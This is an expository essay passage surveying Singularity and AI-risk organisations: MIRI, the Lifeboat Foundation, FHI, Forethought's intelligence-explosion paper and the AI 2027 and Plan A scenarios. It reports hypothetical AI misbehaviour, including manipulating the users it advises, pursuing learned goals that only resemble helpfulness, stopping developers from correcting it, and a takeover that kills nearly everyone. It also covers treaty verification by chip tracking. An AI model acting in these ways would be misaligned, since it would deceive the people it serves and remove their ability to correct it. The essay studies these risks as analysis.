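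Yudkowsky accepted all the factors that Hanson listed as affecting how far a winner pulls ahead, and added several of his own. One of those he emphasized most was recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes a means of improving the competitor. Engelbart's mouse made his engineers a little more efficient but didn't change the brains that did the inventing, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would be improving the inventor. Yudkowsky compared this to the evolution of the human brain, which had let one species take over from its rivals. Hanson replied that he couldn't see why AIs should build on their early wins any better than human teams do.

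Engelbart's story is evidence against a small group of people pulling ahead because they have excellent tools, but it doesn't show what happens when the tools do the research. Yudkowsky's comparison isn't decisive either, because it rests on a single case in which evolution did the designing over millions of years. The central disagreement was about how much more intelligent an AI would become by using its intelligence to improve itself.

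Yudkowsky tried to make that question precise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report that closes the book. He called the crucial quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking to get faster hardware or better algorithms, which increase its capacity to think. Whether this process accelerates or stalls depends on how much each round adds. He looked for evidence in the evolution of the human brain, the history of chess programs and Moore's law. For example, the ancestors of humans gained a great deal of ability from brains only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's, which suggested to him that returns do not fall steeply near the human level. He didn't claim to have measured the returns, but proposed that each side write down its assumptions about them as explicit curves, so that some could be ruled out using historical evidence.

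The report does less to answer Hanson's point about ideas leaking between competitors. Even if self-improvement produces large gains, competitors who can copy one another's ideas might all speed up together, in which case no single machine's goals would decide the outcome.

### Karnofsky's critique

In 2012 a more damaging challenge came from outside the field, from the charity evaluator GiveWell. On its blog, GiveWell (2010) had called it "a shame that many laugh off" discussion of the risks of AI, but did not consider the Institute a good place for donors' money. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky then spent much of two years reading the Institute's work and talking to its supporters. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he still wouldn't recommend the Institute.

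Karnofsky argued first that a Friendly AI would itself be extremely dangerous. Even if the Institute produced a proof that its AI was safe, and a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. The proof might contain an error, the values in it might be terrible in some unforeseen way, or the machine might misunderstand the world. Complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and by the Institute's own account a small error would be enough to cause disaster.

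Karnofsky believed the Institute had ignored a safer option, a kind of program he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, but it doesn't drive the car and has no reason to deceive anyone. An agent, by contrast, works out the best action and then carries it out. Because almost all software could run as a tool, he expected that an AGI could too, and that it could help people solve the safety problem before anyone built an agent. In his view, the Institute was promoting the more dangerous design by preparing to launch a Friendly agent.

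He also found the Institute's scenario far too specific, because its theory would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, in a form to which the theory applied, before lesser AIs had transformed the world. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem irrelevant or meaningless. He compared some of the work to trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use.

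Muehlhauser largely accepted the first objection. He wrote that Friendly AI was very hard but not trying was worse, so the objection had force only if tools were a safer alternative. Yudkowsky had addressed that point in a separate reply, noting that plenty of software already acts without asking, such as trading programs that place orders within microseconds. Advice can be dangerous too. If a superintelligent program recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, its users may have no way to check the claim. A program designed to give advice that people find convincing might also learn to manipulate them. Muehlhauser added that agents are more useful than tools, so even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent.

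Muehlhauser's answer to the third objection changed the Institute's case. He wrote that its mission didn't depend on a very sudden intelligence explosion, though it was understandable that many people thought it did, given the organisation's name. The case rested on the claims that machines will eventually do most tasks because they are cheap to copy and modify, that they won't necessarily do what people like, and that research begun now could improve the odds of a good outcome. The change could be abrupt even without self-improvement. If the hardware for AI arrived long before the software, the first working program could be copied onto billions of machines almost at once.

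Events have favoured Muehlhauser on the tool question. The first widely used language models did little except answer questions, much as Karnofsky expected, but companies soon turned them into agents because agents were worth more to customers. Karnofsky did better on his third objection. The Institute had imagined programmers writing an AI's goals into its code, where someone could inspect them, but the systems that companies later built don't have goals written in their code.

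Muehlhauser admitted that Karnofsky was also right about the organisation. Two former employees had stolen about $118,000 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. The Institute published little for its size, and its most famous supporters, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, did not seem to share its views. Karnofsky rejected the argument that the stakes are large enough to justify a donation however small the probability of success. The Institute's leaders rejected it too, but they said that the probability wasn't tiny.

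Karnofsky remained interested in MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him asking the staff who was doing what, and Yudkowsky replying that he needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that Karnofsky later co-founded, had given MIRI almost $15 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum.

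### A new name

Before that conversation, on 30 January 2013, the Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It had agreed to rename itself "to avoid brand confusion" when it sold the Summit to Singularity University. In its announcement, MIRI said that its mission was unchanged, and that researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan".

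The Institute's supporters had been blunter among themselves about the problems with its name. A 2012 LessWrong post, *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, describes a potential supporter who sent the Institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's growth curves, although the summary never mentioned them. One commenter said they knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the Institute because of its name alone. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* admits that he had also mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil, and that an earlier conversation between them went badly as a result.

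Not everyone on LessWrong wanted to drop the name. It attracted clever people who were comfortable with strange ideas, and some doubted that reading further would have won over a sceptical academic. These are only anecdotes, but they fit how most people understood "the Singularity" after Kurzweil's 2005 book, which was as accelerating change. The Institute's argument didn't depend on that thesis.

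### From mathematics to a ban

After its renaming, MIRI put most of its effort into mathematics. One early problem was how an AI could safely improve itself. A careful AI would rewrite its code only after proving that the new version could be trusted. But the new version would reason in much the same way, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, severely limits how far a formal system can show that what it proves is true. At a week-long workshop in November 2012, four researchers found a way for a system to reason about the truth of its own statements without the classical paradoxes, by assigning probabilities to those statements. MIRI hoped that a similar approach would get around Löb's theorem, though nobody had yet tried it.

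The organisation still left open the possibility of building a superintelligence. Its 2013 mission included a plan to "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". It produced some respected theoretical work, but in 2018 it began keeping most of its new research private, and in 2020 it announced that its main recent line of research had largely failed. Meanwhile, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, AI safety had grown from the pet interest of "a few weird transhumanists" into a respectable field with teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities, while Yudkowsky kept telling everyone that their solutions would fail.

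In 2023 the organisation changed course again. Its new priorities, set out in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, put policy and public communication ahead of research. The main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book keeps the four steps of the older argument and adds a claim about how companies make AI today. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system behaves as they want, but they don't write its goals and can't read them from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who enjoy sweet food and use contraception. A system trained to be helpful might likewise come to want something that only resembles helpfulness in training.

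The comparison with evolution has limits, because developers can notice a problem and start again, which evolution could not do. The book responds with an old argument that developers can correct the failures they see while a system is weak, but the failure that matters would come when it is strong enough to stop them from trying again.

This argument also undercuts the original plan for Friendly AI, which depended on engineers being able to inspect a machine's goals. MIRI therefore limits its current claim to AI built with "present methods" and does not say that superintelligence must always be fatal. If anyone builds a superhuman AI with those methods, it says, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

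In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a draft of the treaty it wants in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Governments would limit the computation used to train an AI and forbid some kinds of research, but people could keep using AI applications that are already safe. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and inspectors would track AI chips because neither country would trust the other's claims. The halt would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

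That was still MIRI's position in late 2026. Its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), introduced a news channel called AI StopWatch and described an event at Yale on the question "Should superintelligence be banned?" In October MIRI updated a memo that collects statements in favour of international AI governance by the Chinese government and prominent figures in China.

MIRI now recommends the kind of treaty that its 2010 paper called hard to enforce. The paper's two reasons still hold, since AI could bring great benefits and gives an advantage to whoever has the best of it. MIRI changed its position because it no longer thinks, as it did in 2010, that a small group of researchers might solve the problem of Friendly AI in time. Governments could verify a treaty more easily by tracking chips, since training the largest models takes a great many of them. But they would first have to agree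 to one, and the statements in the China memo show a willingness to discuss governing AI without promising to stop its development.

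## The Lifeboat Foundation and the plan to survive with protective technology

The Lifeboat Foundation expects the Singularity to be a dangerous time and wants people to have protective technology ready, with space colonies in case the protection fails. It has never set out to build a superintelligence or to ban one. Eric Klien, an online dating entrepreneur, founded it in Nevada and is still its president. The usual founding date is 2002. Monoskop's *Lifeboat Foundation* gives 2009, which must be wrong, because the foundation's own donor list includes someone who joined in January 2003.

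At first the Foundation worried mainly about grey goo, a hypothetical swarm of microscopic machines that would copy themselves, using living things as raw material, until they had consumed much of the biosphere. It wanted to build "space arks" to carry people away from the danger. Salsbury, in *lifeboat foundation overstating nanotech dangers*, liked the idea of the arks but found the website alarmist because it called grey goo inevitable. The Foundation has since taken a more careful position in its *FAQ*, where it accepts that engineers could fairly easily design machines that wouldn't get out of control. It now worries more about people who might release goo on purpose, much as hobbyists write computer viruses.

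### The mission statement

A novelist who joined the Foundation's board wrote in *Scientific Advisory Board* (2006) that its mission was to ensure that humanity adopts genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "safely as we move towards the Singularity". The FAQ's version begins with "encouraging scientific advancements", followed by helping humanity survive existential risks.

Klien explained the first clause of the mission in August 2007, in a guest post on the blog Atlas Shrugs. He thought faith in science had become a religion, and that accelerating technology would soon make it capable of mass human sacrifice. He called the Foundation's pro-science wording a "Trojan Horse meme", which he hoped would bring in enough resources to save "at least SOME people". But many of the Foundation's supporters, including Kurzweil, are sincere enthusiasts for technology, and its programmes call for a great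 deal of new science.

Most of the Lifeboat Foundation's proposals follow from the next part of its mission, to hasten defensive technology. The Foundation argues that slowing down dangerous technologies is usually not feasible, because no single government can protect the world, a strict treaty with full transparency would be hard to obtain, and a world government might become an oppressor. It therefore wants people to try to have defences ready before the weapons arrive, with space colonies as a last resort. It would still give up a dangerous capability where that is practical. For example, it objected when the US government put the genome of the 1918 flu virus on the Internet, and it supports the American programme that helped former Soviet countries to dispose of weapons.

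The Foundation and the Singularity Institute both planned for the Singularity but meant different things by it. The Institute meant an intelligence explosion, so it tried to work out how to design a safe machine. The Foundation, in its mission, treats the Singularity as a period in which several technologies give small groups, or even one person, the power to destroy the world. According to its FAQ, engineered viruses were already dangerous, nanotechnology might follow by 2020, and robotics, which includes AI, could become dangerous as early as 2035. Humanity would therefore have to survive two other dangers before AI became one, and a safe machine would come too late to help with them. For AI itself, the FAQ endorses the Institute's Friendly AI. Michael Anissimov worked for both organisations, first as the Institute's advocacy director and later as a fundraising director for the Foundation.

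### Engineered viruses

The Lifeboat Foundation launched four programmes in August 2006 and announced eleven more, according to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006). The Foundation divides its programmes into "shields", which are meant to prevent a disaster, and "preservers", which are meant to help civilisation survive one. Some of the plans concern the very distant future, such as the SunShield, which would deal with the Sun becoming a red giant.

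The BioShield is much more practical. The FAQ proposes a $100 billion programme to develop technologies against viruses, and *BioShield*, which Maurer wrote with other members of the advisory board, goes into detail. All companies that make DNA to order would screen the orders for dangerous sequences. They would need better watch-lists, because lists that flag whole organisms produce more false alarms than staff can check by hand at a firm that fills a thousand orders a day. A confidential hotline would advise scientists before risky experiments, since biologists often don't know enough about weapons to recognise the risk. *BioShield* gives the example of a government-funded study of how toxic botox is. The study's method involved stabilising the ultrapure toxin, which the United States and the Soviet Union had both failed to do in the 1960s.

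The report also recommends that governments stockpile antiviral drugs and two reusable respirators for every citizen. Its longer-term goals are faster gene sequencing, a universal flu vaccine and drugs that block a virus's genes.

But the defences may not be ready in time. An attacker needs one virus that works, while defenders need to detect it, develop a treatment, manufacture the treatment and get it to everyone. Maurer argues that regulation can slow the development of bioweapons "until the BioShield is complete". The Foundation has also proposed a SecurityPreserver, which would use surveillance to find terrorists before they attack. Both ideas are reasonable, but they depend on slowing attackers down, and the Foundation began from the belief that slowing dangerous technology is usually not feasible. Screening DNA orders might work because many would-be attackers would have to order DNA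 from a company. MIRI's proposed treaty similarly relies on AI developers' need for large numbers of chips. Where there is no such bottleneck, the Foundation has little reason to expect defences to be ready first. Respirators largely avoid the problem, because they can protect people against an airborne virus that nobody has seen before.

### Machines that copy themselves

The threat the NanoShield is meant to stop would leave even less time to respond. The Foundation's brochure quotes a scenario of Kurzweil's in which nanobots spread through the living world for several weeks, using only one in every thousand trillion of its carbon atoms. They then multiply where they are. Kurzweil estimates that the fifty doublings needed to increase their numbers a thousand trillionfold would take about 90 minutes. A defence would have to find the nanobots while they were still spreading or respond within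 minutes.

The FAQ therefore proposes an "immune system" for the planet, a network of sensors and defensive machines that would detect and stop hostile nanotechnology. It builds on the active shield suggested by Eric Drexler, the engineer who first described grey goo. A system that responds this quickly would have to act largely without human approval, which would make it dangerous, as the FAQ acknowledges. Its owners could use it to oppress everyone else, and a software bug or a hacker could turn it against the people it was supposed to protect. An article in Nanotechnology Now (2004) had already called Drexler's idea "seemingly suicidal". The Foundation lists these dangers as side effects, but the FAQ offers no way to prevent them.

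The Foundation has not tried to build such a system. Its spokesman Philippe Van Nedervelde said in *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) that it would not pay for "orbiting laser platforms in the near future". The fund would instead support a two-year, $30,000 theoretical study by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas.

In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of “Thermal Censorship”*, Freitas asks whether grey goo made of diamond-like parts could copy itself at ordinary temperatures. His calculations suggested that a machine could build diamond reliably, atom by atom, at about −190 °C, but that at room temperature competing chemical reactions might put some atoms in the wrong place. One error can ruin a part, and a microscopic machine has no room for spare production lines or checks at every step. If errors were common enough, the goo would stop copying itself. Small factories with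 built-in refrigeration would still work, so people could keep the benefits of the technology.

If Freitas is right, nature already provides much of the protection, without the risks of a planetary immune system. It isn't clear whether he finished the study. By the end of 2020, neither the nanotechnology that the Foundation feared nor the shield against it had appeared.

### Unfriendly AI

In *AIShield*, the Foundation's report on AI, Bach, Berleant and Potapov write that "the best defense against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI," which is not a shield in the same sense. Like the Singularity Institute, they doubt that people could do much to counter a superhuman machine with badly chosen goals, such as one that eradicated malaria by killing all mammals.

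They also suggest building AIs with empathy, checking advanced systems for signs of self-awareness, and granting them equal rights. They argue that machines will otherwise be less inclined to respect human rights after overtaking us. They even recommend treating farm animals more kindly, to set the machines a good example. But elsewhere in the report, they say that human emotions are a product of evolution and that designers are unlikely to build them into an AI. A machine without such feelings might not care how people had treated it or their animals.

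Bach and colleagues use "the AI singularity" in the event horizon sense. They conclude that nobody can assign probabilities to the dangers beyond it, so people should imagine as many dangers as possible and guard against them all. But no organisation can guard against everything, and without probabilities it can't tell which dangers to address first.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had raised a similar difficulty when Klien invited him to join the advisory board. In *Missing the boat*, Aaronson (2005) declined because he thought grey goo improbable, and because nobody can say with confidence which precautions against such unlikely events would help. For example, he wrote, a space ark might reveal our existence to hostile aliens whom we could defeat only with the grey goo we had outlawed for our own safety. He didn't think this likely, but he had no idea whether it was more or less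 likely than the Foundation's scenarios. The argument is strong against elaborate defences such as the NanoShield, but it hardly applies to respirators, which would be useful in an ordinary epidemic.

In January 2026 the Lifeboat Foundation still listed MIRI's Friendly AI proposal as its answer to unfriendly AI, although MIRI no longer expects anyone to solve that problem in time. The Foundation's own contribution has been small. In April 2015 it launched a prototype chatbot because it thought Friendly AI research produced only papers and nothing to interest the public (Lifeboat Foundation, 2015). It hoped the chatbot would explain the risks and benefits of AI and help researchers develop algorithms for later work.

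### Arks and bunkers

If the shields fail, the Foundation wants some people to be living elsewhere. Its *Save Humanity* calls for colonies on the Moon and in deep space, sealed bunkers on Earth, and spacecraft that could evacuate as many people as possible. In its FAQ, the Foundation expects lotteries and "lifeboat scholarships" for people who can't afford a place.

People would take their conflicts with them, but the foundation argues in its FAQ that a small colony is much easier to protect. Earth, it says, would need security six million times as strict as a colony's to have the same chance of survival. The figure apparently comes from dividing a world population of six billion by the 1,000 people planned for each colony. This assumes that danger rises in proportion to population, which is crude because a colony is also more fragile than a planet. The better argument is that if a disaster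 struck one colony, the others would survive and could learn from it.

The Lifeboat Foundation's *Supplemental FAQ* answers several other objections. It says that grey goo couldn't escape Earth's gravity on its own, and that guards could search passengers for stray replicators before they boarded. It recommends putting the colonies as far from Earth as possible in case a meteor strike threw some goo into space. When a reader cites a NASA finding that a colony would need hundreds of thousands of people to support any industry, the Foundation replies that the study must be out of date. It adds that human stem cells and robots would in theory be enough, but nobody has the technology this would require.

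The Foundation's last resort, a refuge, offers little protection from a superintelligence, the danger that most people now associate with the Singularity. A hostile machine with greater abilities than ours could make plans and build rockets, which grey goo can't. A commenter on Aaronson's post wrote in 2005 that robots could easily chase down anyone who fled, or persuade people not to leave. The FAQ recommends colonies against nanotechnology, antimatter bombs and accidents with particle accelerators, but for robotics it recommends only Friendly AI.

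### Boards, awards and money

The Foundation is best known for its advisory boards. They had about 200 members in the mid-2000s and now have more than 3,000, including at various times Bostrom, several Nobel laureates and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The boards cover most subjects, and SourceWatch's *Lifeboat Foundation* describes one on religion and spirituality. The Foundation calls them a think tank, and some members have written its reports, but others seem to do little beyond lending their names. Aaronson was invited by email, and Sonia Arrison, a writer and board member, described the Foundation in 2010 as "basically a Website, that raises money for various things". A famous name on the list is therefore weak evidence that the person has examined the programmes.

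The Foundation also gives a yearly Guardian Award, officially to a leading scientist who has helped protect humanity from existential risks. Kurzweil won it in 2005 and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in 2023, but winners also include non-scientists such as the investor Warren Buffett, in 2002, and Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelenskyy, in 2022.

The Lifeboat Foundation's known income is tiny compared with the $100 billion it wants for the BioShield. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in 2011 that the foundation had raised a little over $500,000 in total and spent most of it on conferences and papers. The foundation credits Kurzweil with gifts of about $10,400 and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with $10,600. It has also published an anthology of essays and science fiction, and paid for students' experiments to fly on a high-altitude glider.

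The cryptocurrency news site Protos has asked what became of the more than 1,100 bitcoins it counted in donations to the Lifeboat Foundation, which would later have been worth millions of dollars (*Lifeboat Foundation’s donations are a blast from crypto past*). Protos reported that the Foundation appeared to have used its bitcoin only to buy mining equipment and to trade (*What happened to the Lifeboat Foundation’s Bitcoin Endowment Fund?*, 2021). It also found almost nothing in the wallets listed on the Foundation’s website (*Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go*).

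The US tax authority revoked the Foundation's charitable status in 2020 because it had not filed the required documents for three years. Gudsy's charity directory entry, *Lifeboat Foundation*, lists the Foundation as tax-exempt again from August 2024 but gives no income figure. According to Protos, the Foundation's last filing before the revocation dated from 2016, so its recent finances are largely unknown.

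There is little outside assessment of the Foundation's plans. Aaronson and Salsbury wrote a few paragraphs each, and reporters have mostly asked about the money. Protos says the Foundation has shown no public proof of work on the shields or the space habitats. The Foundation said in January 2026 that it had begun to design its first ark, more than nineteen years after it launched the Space Habitats programme.

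## Research institutes that prepare for an intelligence explosion

Universities mostly studied the Singularity under other names. The Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, which Nick Bostrom directed from its founding in 2005, had as its stated subject big-picture questions about humanity and its prospects. It was part of the Faculty of Philosophy and of an interdisciplinary research school, and it gave people who worried about superintelligence an academic standing that the Singularity Institute and the Lifeboat Foundation could not.

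In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought these worries to a wide public, Bostrom explained that he avoided the word "singularity" because people had used it in too many different senses and it had acquired "techno-utopian connotations" that had little to do with his argument. He kept "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence", and he expressed the speed of improvement as the effort applied to improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. He still took seriously the possibility that AI could go from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days.

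Others at Oxford have also been careful with the word "singularity". Ord, who worked at the institute, complains that futurists often use it with "an almost mystical undertone", and he uses it only in its mathematical sense.

The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. By then other organisations were doing similar work.

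The Future of Life Institute shows that an existential-risk organisation doesn't need a Singularity in its mission. According to *Our mission*, the institute has worked since 2014 to steer "transformative technology" towards benefiting life and away from "extreme large-scale risks", because humanity already has the power to destroy all life on Earth. It works on nuclear war and militarised AI as well as advanced AI. Most of this work would still make sense if AI stopped improving. But to decide how urgent AI is compared with nuclear weapons, the institute needs some view of how quickly AI will improve.

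### How a century could fit into a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), two researchers at Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. This period would begin soon after AI systems together contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. They think this is likely to happen within twenty years and could well happen within ten.

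To show what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. On this timeline, astronauts walk on the Moon in 1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Human thinking would not speed up, so they also suggest imagining the century at its normal length, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

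Their estimate starts from the growth of research effort. The number of human researchers rises by about 4 per cent a year. The computing power that companies have for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold. Together these trends let the number of AI workers grow about 25-fold a year. This hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI matches the human contribution, the total grows nearly as fast as the number of AI workers.

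More effort does not bring proportionally more progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and find the easy ideas first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. λ is set at 0.75, so doubling research effort raises the rate of progress by only about 68 per cent. β is set at 2.4, so each time the level of technology doubles, maintaining the same rate of progress takes far more effort.

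If effort grows steadily, the growth rate of technology settles at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. When effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 1.25 per cent, which the researchers treat as the normal pace. Going ten times faster requires effort to grow by 40 per cent a year. Effort must also jump about 21.5-fold at the start, because otherwise technology would take years to reach the new pace. Together, the jump and a decade of growth raise effort about 620-fold. Without the jump, effort would have to double roughly every year and would end the decade about a thousand times higher.

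Even their conservative forecast is far above this. It assumes that a shortage of power stops companies from enlarging their training runs, that AI doesn't speed up its own development in a feedback loop, and that other improvements slow by about 30 per cent. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which, by the equation, amounts to more than three hundred years of progress. The paper later gives the conservative figure as ten billion-fold, which doesn't match the yearly rate.

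MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument for a century of progress in a decade therefore depends on AI that can replace human researchers, and on trends continuing for years after it arrives. It doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, despite the paper's title. They give a self-accelerating software loop roughly even odds, based on estimates of the returns to research.

The equation also treats research as pure thought. Researchers have to wait for drug trials and build laboratories, and extra thinking becomes less useful when experiments are scarce. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required growth in effort from a thousandfold to 10,000-fold. They argue that AI could design much better experiments and replace some of them with simulations, and that slow fields such as particle physics wouldn't hold back mathematics or computer science.

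This is the weakest part of their case, because the allowance assumes that enough extra thought can always make up for missing experiments. In a footnote that credits Phil Trammell for the point, they try an equation in which each doubling of research effort adds the same fixed amount to the speed of progress. Before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, ten million times the effort then produces growth of 19.6 per cent a year, not much above the 15 per cent that this version requires. They concede that the case then "no longer seems clear".

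An average could also mislead people about what to prepare for. If most of the century's progress came in mathematics and software, new weapons and medicines that need long physical testing might arrive much later than the phrase "a century in a decade" suggests.

### More than the control of AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote the paper partly to oppose the all-or-nothing view that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will take over and nothing else will matter, while one with the right goals will solve every remaining problem. They accept that an AI takeover is a serious danger but describe many others that could arise even if machines did exactly what their owners wanted.

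The most worrying risk is probably a takeover by people. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A ruler with a robot army and an AI bureaucracy would not need their consent, and could preserve the regime for a very long time by copying loyal AI systems unchanged. New weapons might also favour attackers. Enough lethal, insect-sized drones to target every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. Like the Lifeboat Foundation, MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about engineered diseases and machines that build things atom by atom.

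Some of the challenges are mostly legal and moral. Companies may create vast numbers of AI systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious, and will have a financial reason to train them to deny that they have interests. If the systems deserve political rights, "one AI instance, one vote" would give power to whichever of them copied itself fastest. The first country to reach the resources in space could use them to dominate the others without fighting a war. AI could also spread persuasive falsehoods, or make people so suspicious of persuasion that they ignored good advice.

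MacAskill and Moorhouse also include opportunities, such as far higher incomes and agreements between rival governments that AI could help verify. They admit that developments nobody has imagined may outnumber those on the list, so they favour measures that would improve decisions in general, such as reliable AI forecasters and a better understanding of AI among officials.

### What can't wait for superintelligence

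MacAskill and Moorhouse think it makes sense to leave some problems to a safe superintelligence once it is built. For example, they see little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster, and limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now.

But some dangers may come before the help does. A group could use AI of only intermediate ability to seize a country, and would then control whatever superintelligence came later. Some opportunities will also pass before the help arrives. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement has lasted almost sixty years. Treaties take years to negotiate. Elected leaders serve for years at a time, so those in charge during an intelligence explosion may be elected before it begins.

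Their most interesting argument is that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Both could therefore agree now to share, but once one has superintelligence, it has no reason to make the deal and may have no reason to keep one it made earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that such promises are very hard to make credible, and suggest that AI might help.

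They would also like decision-makers to agree in advance on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Without an agreed sign, each step might look too small to justify a response.

One of their ideas for slowing the explosion is to start it sooner, by having researchers improve algorithms faster today. AI would then have fewer improvements left to find when it took over the research, and the peak would be lower. This might work, but it would also leave governments less time to prepare.

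### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, works through one course of events in detail, whereas Forethought covers many possible problems. Its best-known scenario, AI 2027, came out in April 2025. In the accompanying forecasts, the project predicts AI with superhuman coding ability in 2027 and general superintelligence in 2028. In one of the scenario's two endings, the leading American company keeps racing against China and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

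The dates depend on a milestone called the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineers do, but much faster and more cheaply. One method in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* extends a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. The forecast assumes no war, pandemic or serious supply disruption, and no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves.

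For the steps after that, the team estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone on their own, then adjusted for how much AI would speed them up. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and assumes no increase in training compute, so it describes a software intelligence explosion. AI 2027 therefore depends more on recursive self-improvement than Forethought's century in a decade does. If AI coders sped up AI research only slightly, superintelligence would not follow within about a year.

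AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) later moved the forecast for the full automation of coding back by about three to five years, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. That is a big change for a forecast less than a year old, though the original date of March 2027 was still five months away in October 2026.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a scenario offered as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

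The agreement doesn't require the two countries to trust each other. As in MIRI's proposed treaty, inspectors track AI chips, which is feasible because only a few factories make them and large data centres are visible from space. Each country installs devices in the other's facilities to enforce pauses in training, and places its newest computers where the other could reach them if the deal collapsed. Companies publish their research so that none can hide a dangerous breakthrough. While writing the scenario, the team realised that much of the technology for checking such a deal didn't exist, so they wrote in a crash programme to develop it.

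The political conditions are harder to bring about. Plan A assumes that both governments come to see superintelligence as near and dangerous, and act on this belief early enough. One reader replied to the AI Futures Project that American politicians don't usually connect AI with China in this way. He also thought a government that accepted the danger might simply take over the AI companies, a possibility he could not find in the plan. Another reader wished the team had said more about what happens if recursive self-improvement stalls.

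### Insurance against an uncertain event

If an intelligence explosion never comes, much of this work could be wasted. It might also do harm, because detailed accounts of a coming superintelligence can make it seem inevitable and so encourage people to race to build it. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the EA Forum, one commenter doubted that such scenarios had an audience, since politicians would find much of the content too strange to persuade them.

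MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of the preparation is "low-cost when it is not needed". They compare it to home insurance, which people have to buy before a fire starts. This is convincing for many of their proposals. Training civil servants to use AI, or paying a few people to become experts in space law, would be useful even if AI improved slowly. The reply is much less convincing for Plan A. If AI is less dangerous than the team believes, a ten-year delay could deprive the world of a great deal of medical progress and economic growth.

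MacAskill and Moorhouse predict a century of progress in a decade only if companies keep scaling AI and nobody agrees to slow down, so they don't treat it as inevitable. The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A to persuade governments to choose a different future from the one it expects by default. But Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group as believing that people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it. MIRI's proposed treaty, by contrast, sets no end date for its halt.

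## The philosophical argument for a Singularity and the case that it fails

Much of the preparation for an intelligence explosion rests on I. J. Good's short argument, which doesn't explain why each machine should improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply that explanation in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), which grew out of a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He thought academics had neglected an important idea, and he wanted to state the argument precisely enough that anyone who rejected its conclusion would have to say which step was wrong.

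### Three premises

Chalmers defines three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
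4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

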